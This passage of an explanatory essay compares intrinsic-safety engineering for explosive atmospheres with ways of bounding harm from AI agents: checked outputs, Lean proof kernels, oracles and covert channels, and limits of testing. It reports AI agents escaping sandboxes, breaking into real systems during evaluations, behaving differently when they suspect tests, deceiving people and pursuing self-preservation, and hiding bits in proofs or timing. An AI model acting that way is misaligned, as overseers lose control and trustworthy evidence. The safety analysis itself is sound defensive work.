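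The designer should instead apply the rule to everything connected. If any agent in a group has a property, the whole group has it. This is easy to calculate, but a company with dozens of connected agents will almost always have all three properties.

Memory can connect sessions in the same way. An agent might read a supplier's website on Monday and save a note, then load the note on Tuesday while it has access to payroll and email. Each session appears to obey the rule. Kim and colleagues list memory that persists across sessions as the most flexible of three kinds, and warn that attackers can plant false knowledge or instructions in it. The software could label Monday's note as untrusted, but after a few months most of a useful memory might carry that label. The company would then have to clear the memory or treat every session as having property A.

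### Small actions that add up

Limits on each action may not prevent harm from many actions. If 40 agents can each pay out $500 a day without approval, together they can lose $20,000 a day, or $600,000 in 30 days. A fixed balance like the refund agent's would limit the total, even if all 40 agents shared the account.

Some harms appear only when the effects of many agents are combined. Suppose each of a million homes has an agent that can switch on a 2-kilowatt heater when electricity is cheap. One heater does no harm to the grid, so adding up the harm from each heater gives zero. But if the price falls and all the agents respond in the same minute, demand rises by 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, which could cause a blackout. The designer has to add up the power first, then compare the total with what the grid can handle.

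An agent can also reveal protected information through answers that are each permitted. Suppose it may report average salaries but not individual ones. It reports that the average for ten employees is $62,000, and that the average for the other nine without Maria is $60,000. Anyone who sees both answers can calculate that Maria earns 10 × $62,000 − 9 × $60,000 = $80,000.

The rate of attempts matters too, as it did with PTB's capacitor and the reactor's pressure switch. If a filter fails to stop a confidential file once in 370 independent attempts, the file has an even chance of getting out within about eight months at one attempt a day, but within just over four minutes at one attempt a second. Limiting retries would be an important part of the protection.

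### Whether AI components could publish parameters

Some useful parameters for AI components already exist, but they combine in different ways.

| Parameter | How to combine it | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Most money the component can pay out | Add | Debts and harm to other people |
| Electrical power it can switch | Add | Harm from switching off something essential |
| Whether it has A, B or C | A group has a property if any member has it | Harm from only two of the properties |
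| Privacy loss, ε | Add for each answer about the same data | Data the component gets elsewhere |

The last of these comes from differential privacy, a method Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. A database adds random noise to its answers so that including or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. If one answer has an ε of 0.1 and another has 0.2, the two together have an ε of at most 0.3. A database with a total allowance of 1 could give ten answers at 0.1 each and then stop. The limit holds whatever an agent does with the answers, and the noise would make it much harder to work out Maria's salary. But the method is useless for an agent that needs to look up one customer's order.

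No comparable parameter exists for most of what agents do. Kim and colleagues come fairly close to a general data sheet. They describe seven aspects of an agent's design, including its inputs, actions, tools and memory, and illustrate each with three levels of flexibility. The levels help a designer compare agents, but they have no units, so nobody can add one agent's memory to another's tools and compare the total with a threshold. Kim and colleagues also note that the aspects are separate in concept but can depend on each other in practice.

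More basically, nobody has a complete list of the ways AI components can affect each other. A barrier and a sensor interact through a cable, and a few electrical quantities describe nearly everything that matters about the connection. Yet engineers were arguing about one of the interactions more than a century after the bell experiments. Agents interact through text, which can carry facts, passwords or instructions. Even a tool's description can contain an attack, because the model reads it when deciding which tool to use. A manufacturer's capacitance figure also stays valid as long as the hardware is unchanged, whereas a tool's provider can change its description or behaviour overnight.

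Designers can make components easier to combine by restricting what passes between them. PTB's 10,000-ohm resistor did this by preventing the source from quickly recharging the capacitor. Suppose one agent reads product reviews and another buys office supplies. If the first can send only a whole number from 1 to 5, a malicious review can change the rating but cannot give the second agent instructions. The company can check that none of the five possible ratings leads to an unacceptable purchase. If someone later adds a comment box, that check no longer covers everything the first agent can send.

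## Accepting only outputs that can be checked

A company can inspect five possible ratings in advance. There are too many possible computer programs or mathematical proofs for that, but the company can still check each one when it arrives. An untrusted AI proposes an answer, and a small, trusted program accepts or rejects it.

Accepting only checkable outputs works best when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Someone who wants to factor 8,051 may have to try many divisors, but once an AI suggests 83 × 97, a single multiplication shows whether it is right. This check works whether or not the AI is honest, and a wrong suggestion wastes only the time spent checking it.

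To support a bound on harm, the checker must be sound, meaning it never accepts an answer that lacks the required property. It can reject some correct answers, which makes the AI less useful but no more dangerous.

### How Lean checks a proof

Machine-checked mathematics is the clearest example of this design. Lean is a programming language in which people can write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. In most programming languages, a type is a category such as "whole number" or "text", and the computer rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs. In Lean, a theorem is also a type, and its proofs are the expressions that belong to that type. Lean checks a proof by using a fixed set of rules to confirm that the expression has the right type.

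The part of Lean that applies these rules is the kernel. A person, Lean's own automation or an AI may search for a proof by any method, but must give the kernel a complete proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that a reader can therefore ignore bugs in the search and rely on the kernel alone. The kernel is also small enough for other programmers to write their own versions and check the same proofs with them. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents one such version, Lean's designers wanted a simple kernel partly because people kept finding errors in the more complicated kernel of Coq, an older proof checker.

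### Proofs that people could not read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find even slightly better approximations than standard methods give. Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help. But the paper came with a Lean proof, so anyone could confirm the theorem by running a checker, without understanding the paper or trusting the model that wrote it.

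Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns puzzles with on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three has to be in its named position. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve such puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of switches. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi in 1999, found the first version of the refutation completely unreadable. He and other outside experts prepared a clearer version before publication. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "raw research data". This result also had a Lean proof.

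Some of OpenAI's October results had none. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of them, repeats the company's warning that some of these "could have issues". Readers have to judge those papers by understanding them.

### Judging a proof from an untrusted source

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classifies unreviewed AI proofs as potentially malicious and recommends using a program called Comparator for them.

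1. A trusted person writes a challenge file containing the theorem without a proof.
2. The AI supplies a solution file containing the same theorem with a proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, because a Lean file can run any code it likes during this step. It then exports the proof in a simpler format.
4. Outside the sandbox, Comparator confirms that the theorem and every definition it depends on match the challenge. Otherwise, the AI could change what a symbol means and prove something easier.
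5. Comparator confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, so that the AI can't simply assume the theorem. Finally, it runs the proof through one or more kernels.

The kernel can still be wrong. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers released a fix within about an hour, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Even one such bug is serious, because a kernel that accepts one contradiction can accept any theorem.

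The trick worked even through Comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) explains that nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have the kernel's bug. But Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both that bug and a different one in nanoda. An attacker can therefore combine bugs that would hardly ever coincide by accident.

Lean now comes with five kernels, and checking a proof with several of them makes an attack considerably harder. The release notes in The Lean Language Reference list other kernel bugs that could affect Comparator unless it also used an outside checker such as nanoda. A reader who uses all five kernels still has to trust that no invalid proof can pass all five, but that is a much smaller assumption than trusting a language model. The kernels are small programs that people can inspect, and they stay the same from one proof to the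 next.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean limits one kind of harm, accepting a false theorem. If the kernels and the software around them work, nothing the AI writes can make Comparator accept one. But a theorem it accepts may not be the one people wanted.

A proof can be valid but uninformative, as an example from Lean's *Comparator* shows. A challenge asks the AI to supply a statement and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers. The challenge's author expects the statement to be "true" or "false", but the AI could supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. A person or another program therefore has to look at what the AI supplied.

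In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the wording of the Lean theorem on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), the paper's running time for n variables is roughly 2 raised to the power n(log log n)/√(log n), while the Lean version has (log log n)² in place of log log n. Both exponents grow more slowly than n, so either bound is enough to refute the hypothesis.

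Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. The theorem is correct, but the algorithm would not speed up a company's scheduling software.

A correct theorem can also be dangerous. If an AI found a fast way to factor numbers with hundreds of digits and proved that it worked, the kernel would accept the proof, because it checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether publishing it is wise. Criminals could then use the published method to break much of today's encryption.

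### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to AI systems that act. In its design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification sets out which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification in the world model and produces a guarantee, such as a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. Engineers can run this check before the AI controls anything, whereas runtime assurance monitors a machine in operation.

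Suppose an AI designs a controller for a vaccine store, which has to stay within 3 °C of a target of 5 °C. Let d be the difference from the target. In the world model, the controller removes a tenth of the difference each minute, and heat from the walls and door changes the temperature by at most 0.25 °C:

next d = 0.9d + w, where w is between −0.25 and 0.25.

The AI proposes that if the store starts within 2.5 °C of the target, it will always stay within 2.5 °C. The verifier only has to check that a store within the limit now will still be within it a minute later, because the same reasoning then applies to every following minute. The 2.5 °C limit passes because 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.25 = 2.5. A limit of 2 °C would fail, because 0.9 × 2 + 0.25 = 2.05.

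The figure of 2.5 acts as a certificate, something that may be hard to find but is easy to check. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research programme's plan from May 2026, Ammann describes using AI to find much more complicated certificates, such as one for a neural network that controls a power grid. The checker stays small while the AI does the difficult search.

### A proof is only as good as its model

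The main objection is that the guarantee covers only a model of the world, and harm can occur where the real world differs from that model. If someone props the vaccine store's door open and warm air adds 1 °C a minute, the store will be too warm within four minutes, even if it starts at 5 °C. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies only to a store where this never happens.

If the model has a probability m of being wrong in a way that matters, and the verifier has shown that the chance of harm within the model is at most ε, the overall chance of harm could be as high as about m + ε. If m is one in 100 and ε is one in a billion, that bound is about one in 100, and proving a smaller ε would hardly lower it.

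Testing whether the model predicts well only partly answers the objection. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe to use. Errors in the observations, or in how the model represents change, can still lead to unsafe decisions. An AI that searches for the best plan can make this worse. It may choose a plan because the model wrongly predicts it will go well, and end up in the rare situations where the model is least accurate.

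Defenders of the approach can reply that the model doesn't have to describe the whole world. Dalrymple and colleagues require only the detail that matters to the specification, and they want the model to err on the side of caution where feasible. For example, the verifier could assume that heat changes the store's temperature by up to 0.3 °C a minute instead of 0.25. The limit of 3 °C would still hold, because 0.9 × 3 + 0.3 = 3. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research in which AI systems learn models whose error can be measured, which would help a designer choose the margin. But a margin based on ordinary days would be too small if someone propped a door open.

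Engineers can also change the physical system to fit the model. They could give the store two doors that cannot both be open at once, which would make the assumption about heat much more reliable. An intrinsically safe barrier likewise enforces the limits on voltage and current that the model assumes.

This reply is convincing for a vaccine store or a computer chip, which people have built to behave predictably. It is much weaker for an agent that negotiates contracts, because the agent's effects depend on how other people respond. The agent's specification is also harder to write than a temperature range, because nobody has a formula for a fair contract. Ammann expects that as AI takes over writing proofs, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

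### How Safeguarded AI changed course

Dalrymple later led the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checked its outputs.

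ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. It moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that ordinary AI models would probably soon have many of the abilities the programme needed anyway. ARIA also cancelled a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems. Ammann, who has taken over as director, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

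A further reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, is that rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper limits only the AI systems that people run behind it, so even a perfect one would not limit a similar model that someone had downloaded and connected directly to the Internet.

The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA changed focus for other reasons and is letting its existing projects finish, so the change is not evidence that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. But the main objection is also weakest for software, because a program follows written rules that a model can represent exactly, provided the hardware works.

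Ammann gives the example of seL4, an operating system core with a machine-checked proof of correctness. In an American military research programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Larger systems have historically taken far more work to prove correct, and ARIA hopes AI will change this.

Verification may do the most to bound AI when it is applied to the software that enforces limits on the system. In 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped from an isolated environment through an unknown flaw in ordinary software. A proof that the software had no such flaw would have been useful whatever the agents were trying to do, and it would not have required a model of their behaviour.

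### Counting the bits in an answer

Some designs for containing AI restrict it to answering questions. Researchers call such a system an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, warn that most oracles would still have a motive to gain influence by manipulating the people who read their answers. They propose two designs to prevent this. The simpler one limits how much information the oracle can send.

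A choice among N options carries at most log₂N bits, so a choice among 8 options carries at most 3. An answer of 100 characters, each chosen from 32 symbols, carries up to 500 bits, which is more than enough for a persuasive argument or malicious code.

The bits from separate answers add up. An oracle that knew a 128-bit encryption key could leak it in 43 answers of 3 bits each, if someone outside knew how to read them. A limit of 20 answers would hold the total to 60 bits, less than half of the key.

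Even a 3-bit output can be dangerous, because no amount of information is too small to cause harm. If one of the 8 options is to cut off a hospital's electricity, choosing it could cause a disaster. But 8 options are few enough for people to examine them all first. If an engineer asks which of 8 approved pumps to buy, the worst the oracle can do is choose the worst approved pump. The design therefore suits questions for which people can already list acceptable answers, and rules out many of the questions for which they would most want a very capable AI.

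### The confinement problem

An oracle may also be able to send information in ways the designer did not count. If an oracle limited to eight answers can choose which second of a minute to answer in, it has 60 × 8 = 480 possible signals. These carry 8.9 bits, nearly three times the 3 bits the designer allowed.

In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described what he called the confinement problem, the difficulty of ensuring that a program given confidential data can't pass the data to anyone else. Blocking the program's access to the network and shared files is not enough, because the program still affects things that others may observe, such as how busy a shared computer is. Lampson called routes like this, which nobody intended for communication, "covert channels".

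A designer can close some covert channels and narrow others. Releasing every answer exactly at the end of the minute removes the oracle's choice of when to answer and brings the total back to 3 bits. Showing that no other channel remains is much harder, since in principle any effect an outsider can observe might carry information. Limiting the rate of leakage is often more realistic than eliminating it.

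Even a mathematical proof can be a covert channel. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, and an AI that can choose among 8 of them can send 3 bits without making an error that the kernel could detect. A company that only wants to know whether the theorem is true could keep Comparator's verdict and delete the proof. The AI could then send only one bit per theorem, by supplying a valid proof or not, but mathematicians couldn't learn from the deleted proof.

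### Removing the motive to manipulate

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give longer answers. Suppose a regulator asks how much money savers will withdraw from a bank next week. If the oracle predicts a large withdrawal and savers hear about it, they may rush to the bank and make the prediction come true. Rewarding the oracle for accuracy would encourage such predictions.

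The counterfactual oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers, because it is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, the system erases an answer before anyone sees it, later compares it with what happened, and rewards the oracle accordingly. The oracle therefore answers as if nobody will read what it writes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that this is what people want from a warning, because they can learn what would happen if nobody warned them and then prevent it.

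This design makes the oracle learn slowly. If the regulator asks one question a week and the system erases one answer in 100, it can reward the oracle only about once every two years. *Counterfactual Planning* proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the AI's planning model. People could then read every answer, but the predictions would depend on that model.

The design of a counterfactual oracle removes a motive for manipulation, which makes a well-trained oracle less likely to manipulate anyone. But this design doesn't limit the harm an oracle can do either. The oracle can still send any text, including manipulative text if training has given it some other aim, whereas the limit of 3 bits holds whatever its aim.

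### Whether an AI without goals is safe by construction

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further and propose Scientist AI, the model without goals mentioned earlier, as an alternative to AI agents. They cite experiments in which agents deceived people or pursued goals that nobody had given them, such as self-preservation. They call Scientist AI "safe by design" and would also use it as a guardrail for agents.

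Parts of this claim could be true by construction. An engineer can give the model no tools and no memory between questions, and can restrict its output to a single probability. If the model reports that probability as a whole percentage, it has 101 possible answers, so each answer carries at most 6.7 bits. Anyone who inspects the surrounding software can confirm these limits without knowing anything about the model's aims.

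A model's structure and output channel don't determine whether it has goals. Two neural networks can share both and still behave very differently, because training has given them different parameters. Nobody can yet inspect a large model's parameters and confirm that it has no goals, or that it has no knowledge of a dangerous subject. If training never rewarded the model for affecting the world, that is a good reason to expect fewer goals, but it is behaviour-based assurance because the evidence comes from training.

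A model without goals can also become part of a system that has them. Someone could repeatedly ask it which of several actions would probably make the most money, and feed each answer to a program that carries out the chosen action. The combination would be an agent, even though nobody had changed the model.

Scientist AI could be useful as a guardrail even if the claim about goals is false. Suppose it can block an agent's payments but cannot make or alter any. The refund agent from the earlier example could still lose only the $20,000 in its account if the guardrail wrongly approved everything, and customers would have to wait for their refunds if it wrongly blocked everything. Adding the guardrail therefore cannot raise the maximum the agent can pay out. This reasoning fails for actions that prevent harm, such as closing a valve on a leaking pipe, so a designer should not let the guardrail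 block those.

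## What testing a limit can show

Even if an engineer calculates correctly that a circuit can't ignite gas, the finished instrument can still be dangerous, because a part may differ from the drawing or the calculation may have left something out. A laboratory therefore tries to make the finished circuit ignite gas. A company can similarly test an AI system by trying to push it past its limit. If the attempt fails, either the limit works or the test was too weak to break it.

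### How the spark test works

The spark test apparatus scrapes wires across metal inside a chamber of explosive gas. In the 2006 edition of the intrinsic safety standard, as reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, a rotating holder carries four tungsten wires, each 0.2 millimetres thick, above a slotted cadmium disc. The wires are 11 millimetres long and the holder is 10 millimetres above the disc, so the wires bend as they drag across it. The holder turns 80 times a minute, and the disc turns more slowly in the opposite direction. A wire closes the circuit when it touches the disc and breaks it when it slips off.

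For a circuit in hydrogen, the test has four steps.

1. The laboratory fills the chamber with the most easily ignited mixture, 21 per cent hydrogen in air.
2. It calibrates the apparatus with a 24-volt supply and a coil of 95 millihenries carrying 30 milliamperes. The gas has to ignite within 440 revolutions of the wire holder.
3. It connects the circuit under test and runs the apparatus for 400 revolutions (five minutes) if the circuit uses direct current, or 1,000 if it uses alternating current. A single ignition fails the circuit.
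4. It repeats the calibration. If the apparatus is no longer sensitive enough, the result is invalid.

The calibration coil stores ½ × 0.095 × 0.030² joules, or 43 microjoules, close to the 40 microjoules at which a coil can ignite hydrogen. If the apparatus ignites the gas with this coil, it should also detect other circuits near the limit. Without the calibration, a laboratory using the wrong gas mixture could pass circuits that should fail.

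The laboratory repeats the test at every point where the circuit might break or short-circuit, applying the faults that the level of protection requires. For simple circuits, engineers can use the ignition curves instead. But according to the standard, a circuit within the curves may still ignite gas in the test apparatus, because the apparatus varies in sensitivity.

### What a run without failures shows

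Ignition is partly due to chance. A circuit at the standard's limits, before any safety factor, ignites the gas in roughly one contact in 1,000. If each of the four wires makes one contact per revolution, 400 revolutions produce 1,600 contacts. The chance that none of them ignites the gas is 0.999¹⁶⁰⁰, or about 20 per cent.

A simple rule shows how much a clean run can establish. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

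(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand trial refunds without a failure would therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

A spark test of 1,600 contacts can rule out only ignition rates above about one in 530. Showing a rate below one in a million would require running the apparatus continuously for six and a half days and would wear out about 60 wires. Even that might not be enough, because a plant may rely on the circuit for decades.

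### Why laboratories test a more dangerous circuit

Laboratories learn much more from a short test if they make the conditions worse than they will be in the plant. To apply the safety factor of 1.5, a laboratory can raise the circuit's current or voltage, as an assessor does when using the ignition curves. It can instead use a gas that ignites more easily. For hydrogen, it can add oxygen until the calibration coil needs 20 milliamperes to ignite the mixture instead of 30. The standard accepts both methods but states that they are not exactly equivalent.

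This works because ignition becomes much rarer as the voltage or current falls. In PTB's tests of combined capacitance and current, lowering the voltage by 14 per cent made ignition about 80 times rarer. If that trend continued, lowering it by a third, from the test voltage to the real one, would make ignition more than 100,000 times rarer. The exact figure is unreliable, but such a large difference explains why testing a circuit for five minutes at a higher voltage or current can be more informative than testing the real circuit for a week.

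### How much laboratories disagree

These calculations assume that every apparatus is equally sensitive, but sensitivity varies considerably. Silver studied this variation at a Canadian government laboratory (*Variations of ignition sensitivity for V.D.E. standard intrinsic safety apparatus*, 1975).

PTB later organised an international comparison. According to PTB's *Program "Spark Ignition" 2010*, each laboratory received a sealed box containing twelve circuits and had to test each circuit until it had ignited the gas 20 times. Nobody outside PTB knew what the circuits were. *Einführung des internationalen „PTB Ex Proficiency Testing Scheme“ für Vergleiche zwischen Ex-Laboratorien* (Klausmeyer, Wu and colleagues, 2013) compared the average number of contacts that each of 32 laboratories needed for an ignition. On one circuit, a laboratory needed about three times as many as the overall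 average. The largest difference on any circuit was almost sixfold.

Chance can't explain differences this large, because an average of 20 ignitions should typically be off by only about 22 per cent (1/√20). On every circuit, a few laboratories also needed far too many contacts. This error is more dangerous because an insensitive apparatus can pass a circuit that ought to fail.

Calibration can catch only some of these errors. Klausmeyer and colleagues found that a laboratory that got a very different result on one circuit did not necessarily get one on the others. Success with the calibration coil is therefore limited evidence that the apparatus is sensitive enough for, say, a capacitor.

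Part of the variation comes from the contacts. In *Experimental results for internal resistance variability of testing apparatus*, Darie, Burian and colleagues found that the resistance between wire and disc varied widely as the wire crossed grooves in the cadmium. More recent Romanian measurements, in *On energy discharge profile in spark test apparatus* (2025), show that spark energies during calibration cluster around several values, so a single run probably mixes several kinds of spark. Humidity and the gas mixture also contribute to the variation.

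IECEx's *Recommendations for performing spark ignition tests with spark test apparatus (STA)* (2013) warns that sensitivity can also change when the apparatus has not been used for about a month. It recommends running the apparatus in air for 20,000 revolutions, or about four hours, even if the calibration succeeds.

A circuit may pass a test because it has stopped working. IECEx gives the example of a circuit with a temperature limiter that could switch it off as it warms up during the test. The operator would see no ignitions and might not realise that no current was flowing. IECEx therefore recommends watching the voltage and current on an oscilloscope throughout the test.

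Klausmeyer and colleagues do not think the disagreement endangers safety, because the test combines many worst-case conditions that would not occur together in practice. The steep fall in ignition as voltage is reduced supports this view. If PTB's capacitive circuit is typical, a sixfold difference in contacts corresponds to only about 6 per cent in voltage, which is small compared with a safety factor of 1.5. Klausmeyer's group is more concerned about unfair competition, presumably because a manufacturer could benefit from using an insensitive laboratory.

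Comparisons like PTB's are now compulsory for laboratories in the IECEx certification system, and they seem to help. *The "PTB Ex proficiency testing scheme"* (Krause, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that results in newer programmes on enclosures and batteries became more consistent when laboratories repeated the tests. The remaining differences came partly from mistakes and partly from standards that left room for interpretation.

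### The 1998 retest and an electronic replacement

Two widely used, certified power supplies failed a retest in 1998, according to Mining3's *Electronic spark tester available for testing*. Mining3, an Australian mining research organisation, does not give the cause. The supplies may have been dangerous all along, but a borderline product can also pass one test and fail the next. A circuit that ignites the gas once in 1,600 contacts on average would pass about 37 per cent of the time.

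The incident led the Australian coal industry's research programme to fund work on a better test. From 2011, Mining3 and PTB developed an electronic tester that needs no gas. It imitates the electrical effect of a spark as a contact opens, and measures how the power supply responds. The tester gives a number for how close the supply is to the limit, whereas the old test gives only a pass or a fail. Engineers might also be able to use it at the plant, before they install a supply.

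Mining3 describes the device as a first version that needs further development and acceptance by the industry. It probably can't replace every spark test, because a capacitive circuit is dangerous when a contact closes, not when it opens. Engineers still need real explosions to find out which sparks ignite gas.

### Testing how a model behaves

The 3/n rule also applies to AI models if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Both conditions are hard to meet. A company that has run 3 million ordinary requests without a failure has learned little about the rare inputs an attacker would look for.

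Tests of behaviour also lack a good equivalent of the safety factor. Engineers know that more current makes ignition more likely, and roughly how much more. Testers can write more tempting or confusing requests, but nobody knows how to convert a model's failure rate on those requests into its failure rate in ordinary use. The forecasts that Jones and colleagues made from the most dangerous queries in a sample are a partial substitute.

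The model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in them. Only 300,000 of 3 million clean trials would be evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the company could rule out only failure rates above one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. Even this is optimistic, because the situations where a model could do the most harm may be the easiest to recognise as tests. If the model recognised every test, the trials would show nothing about real use.

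Training can cause a similar problem even when the model does not suspect it is being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has just taught it to do well on benchmarks. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

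A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In the security evaluations described earlier, Claude broke into real systems from machines it had been told were offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth such incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic had missed it in an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

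The faulty limit would have been much easier to find than the behaviour that followed. Before each evaluation, someone could have tried to open an outside website from the test machine. If the page had loaded, they would have known the machine was online, however the model would go on to behave.

### Testing the limit itself

Testing a limit is narrower than testing behaviour because the company only needs to know whether the enforcement layer stops an action, not whether the AI will attempt it. Testers can therefore leave the model out and send requests directly to the enforcement layer, much as Muruaga inserted an attacker's tool call, so it doesn't matter whether the model would have recognised the test.

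Suppose a refund agent's only payment tool accepts any amount up to $500 in whole cents. A program can try all 50,000 permitted amounts in a few minutes, then try negative amounts, amounts above $500 and text where a number belongs. But testers could never try every message that might persuade the agent to make a payment.

The order and timing of requests are harder to cover with tests. Suppose an agent has paid out $19,600 of the $20,000 in its account, then sends two payments of $400 at the same moment. If the software checks the balance for both before subtracting either, both go through and the account is $400 overdrawn. With more simultaneous payments, the loss could be much larger.

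In ordinary use, such a coincidence might happen once in a million payments. Testers can make it common by sending thousands of requests at once and slowing down the database. As with raising the current in a spark test, a fault that would take years to appear may then appear within minutes. Testers should also repeat the calibration step, for example by removing the balance check from a copy of the system and confirming that their test detects the change. If it doesn't, passing the test is little evidence that the limit holds.

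A limit also needs testing after it goes into use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, says that Anthropic took some time to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen requests or answers for chemical and biological misuse. Sending the classifiers a known dangerous request every day might have revealed the gap much sooner.

### When a model is not capable enough to do serious harm

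An AI system may be safe because it would not try to cause a disaster, because something would stop it, or because it is not capable of causing one. Anthropic uses all three arguments in its August report to conclude that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that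 Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

While a model is far from being able to carry out a complicated attack, its limited capability is a good reason for confidence that it won't succeed at one, whatever its aims. Testers still have to consider whether the model is hiding its abilities.

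It is becoming harder to show what models can't do. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, 38 of its hardest software tasks were not hard enough to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, the company's best tests of automated research have also saturated, meaning models now score too well for the tests to measure further progress.

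By November, METR was less sure how much margin had remained in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

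How long a judgement like METR's stays valid depends on how far the models are from dangerous abilities and how fast they are improving. Suppose that in July dangerous abilities were a year away at the previous rate of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that speed, dangerous abilities would have been only six months away in July, and more than half of that time would have passed before METR published its October review.

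Even six months could be too long, because relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger, as Anthropic acknowledges in its report. It is therefore safer to treat the judgement as covering only the models METR considered, and to make a new one before using a stronger model.

The resistor in a barrier limits current just as well when someone connects a more capable instrument, but a software limit may not hold against a more capable model. A test by people or by today's models shows only that those testers found no way through. A company should therefore test its software limits again before it gives an agent a stronger model, preferably by having the new model attack a copy of the system that can't reach anything important.

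## Certification, installation and inspection

A laboratory tests a few samples of an instrument, but the factory may sell thousands, and plants may use them for decades. Other people choose where to put them, run cables to them and repair them. Any of these people can make a mistake that lets a safe circuit ignite gas, so explosion protection has separate checks for each stage of an instrument's life.

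A pressure transmitter in a hydrogen plant, for example, may connect to the control room through a barrier. Several organisations must each approve some part of this system before anyone switches it on, and none of them checks all of it.

### How ATEX and IECEx divide the work

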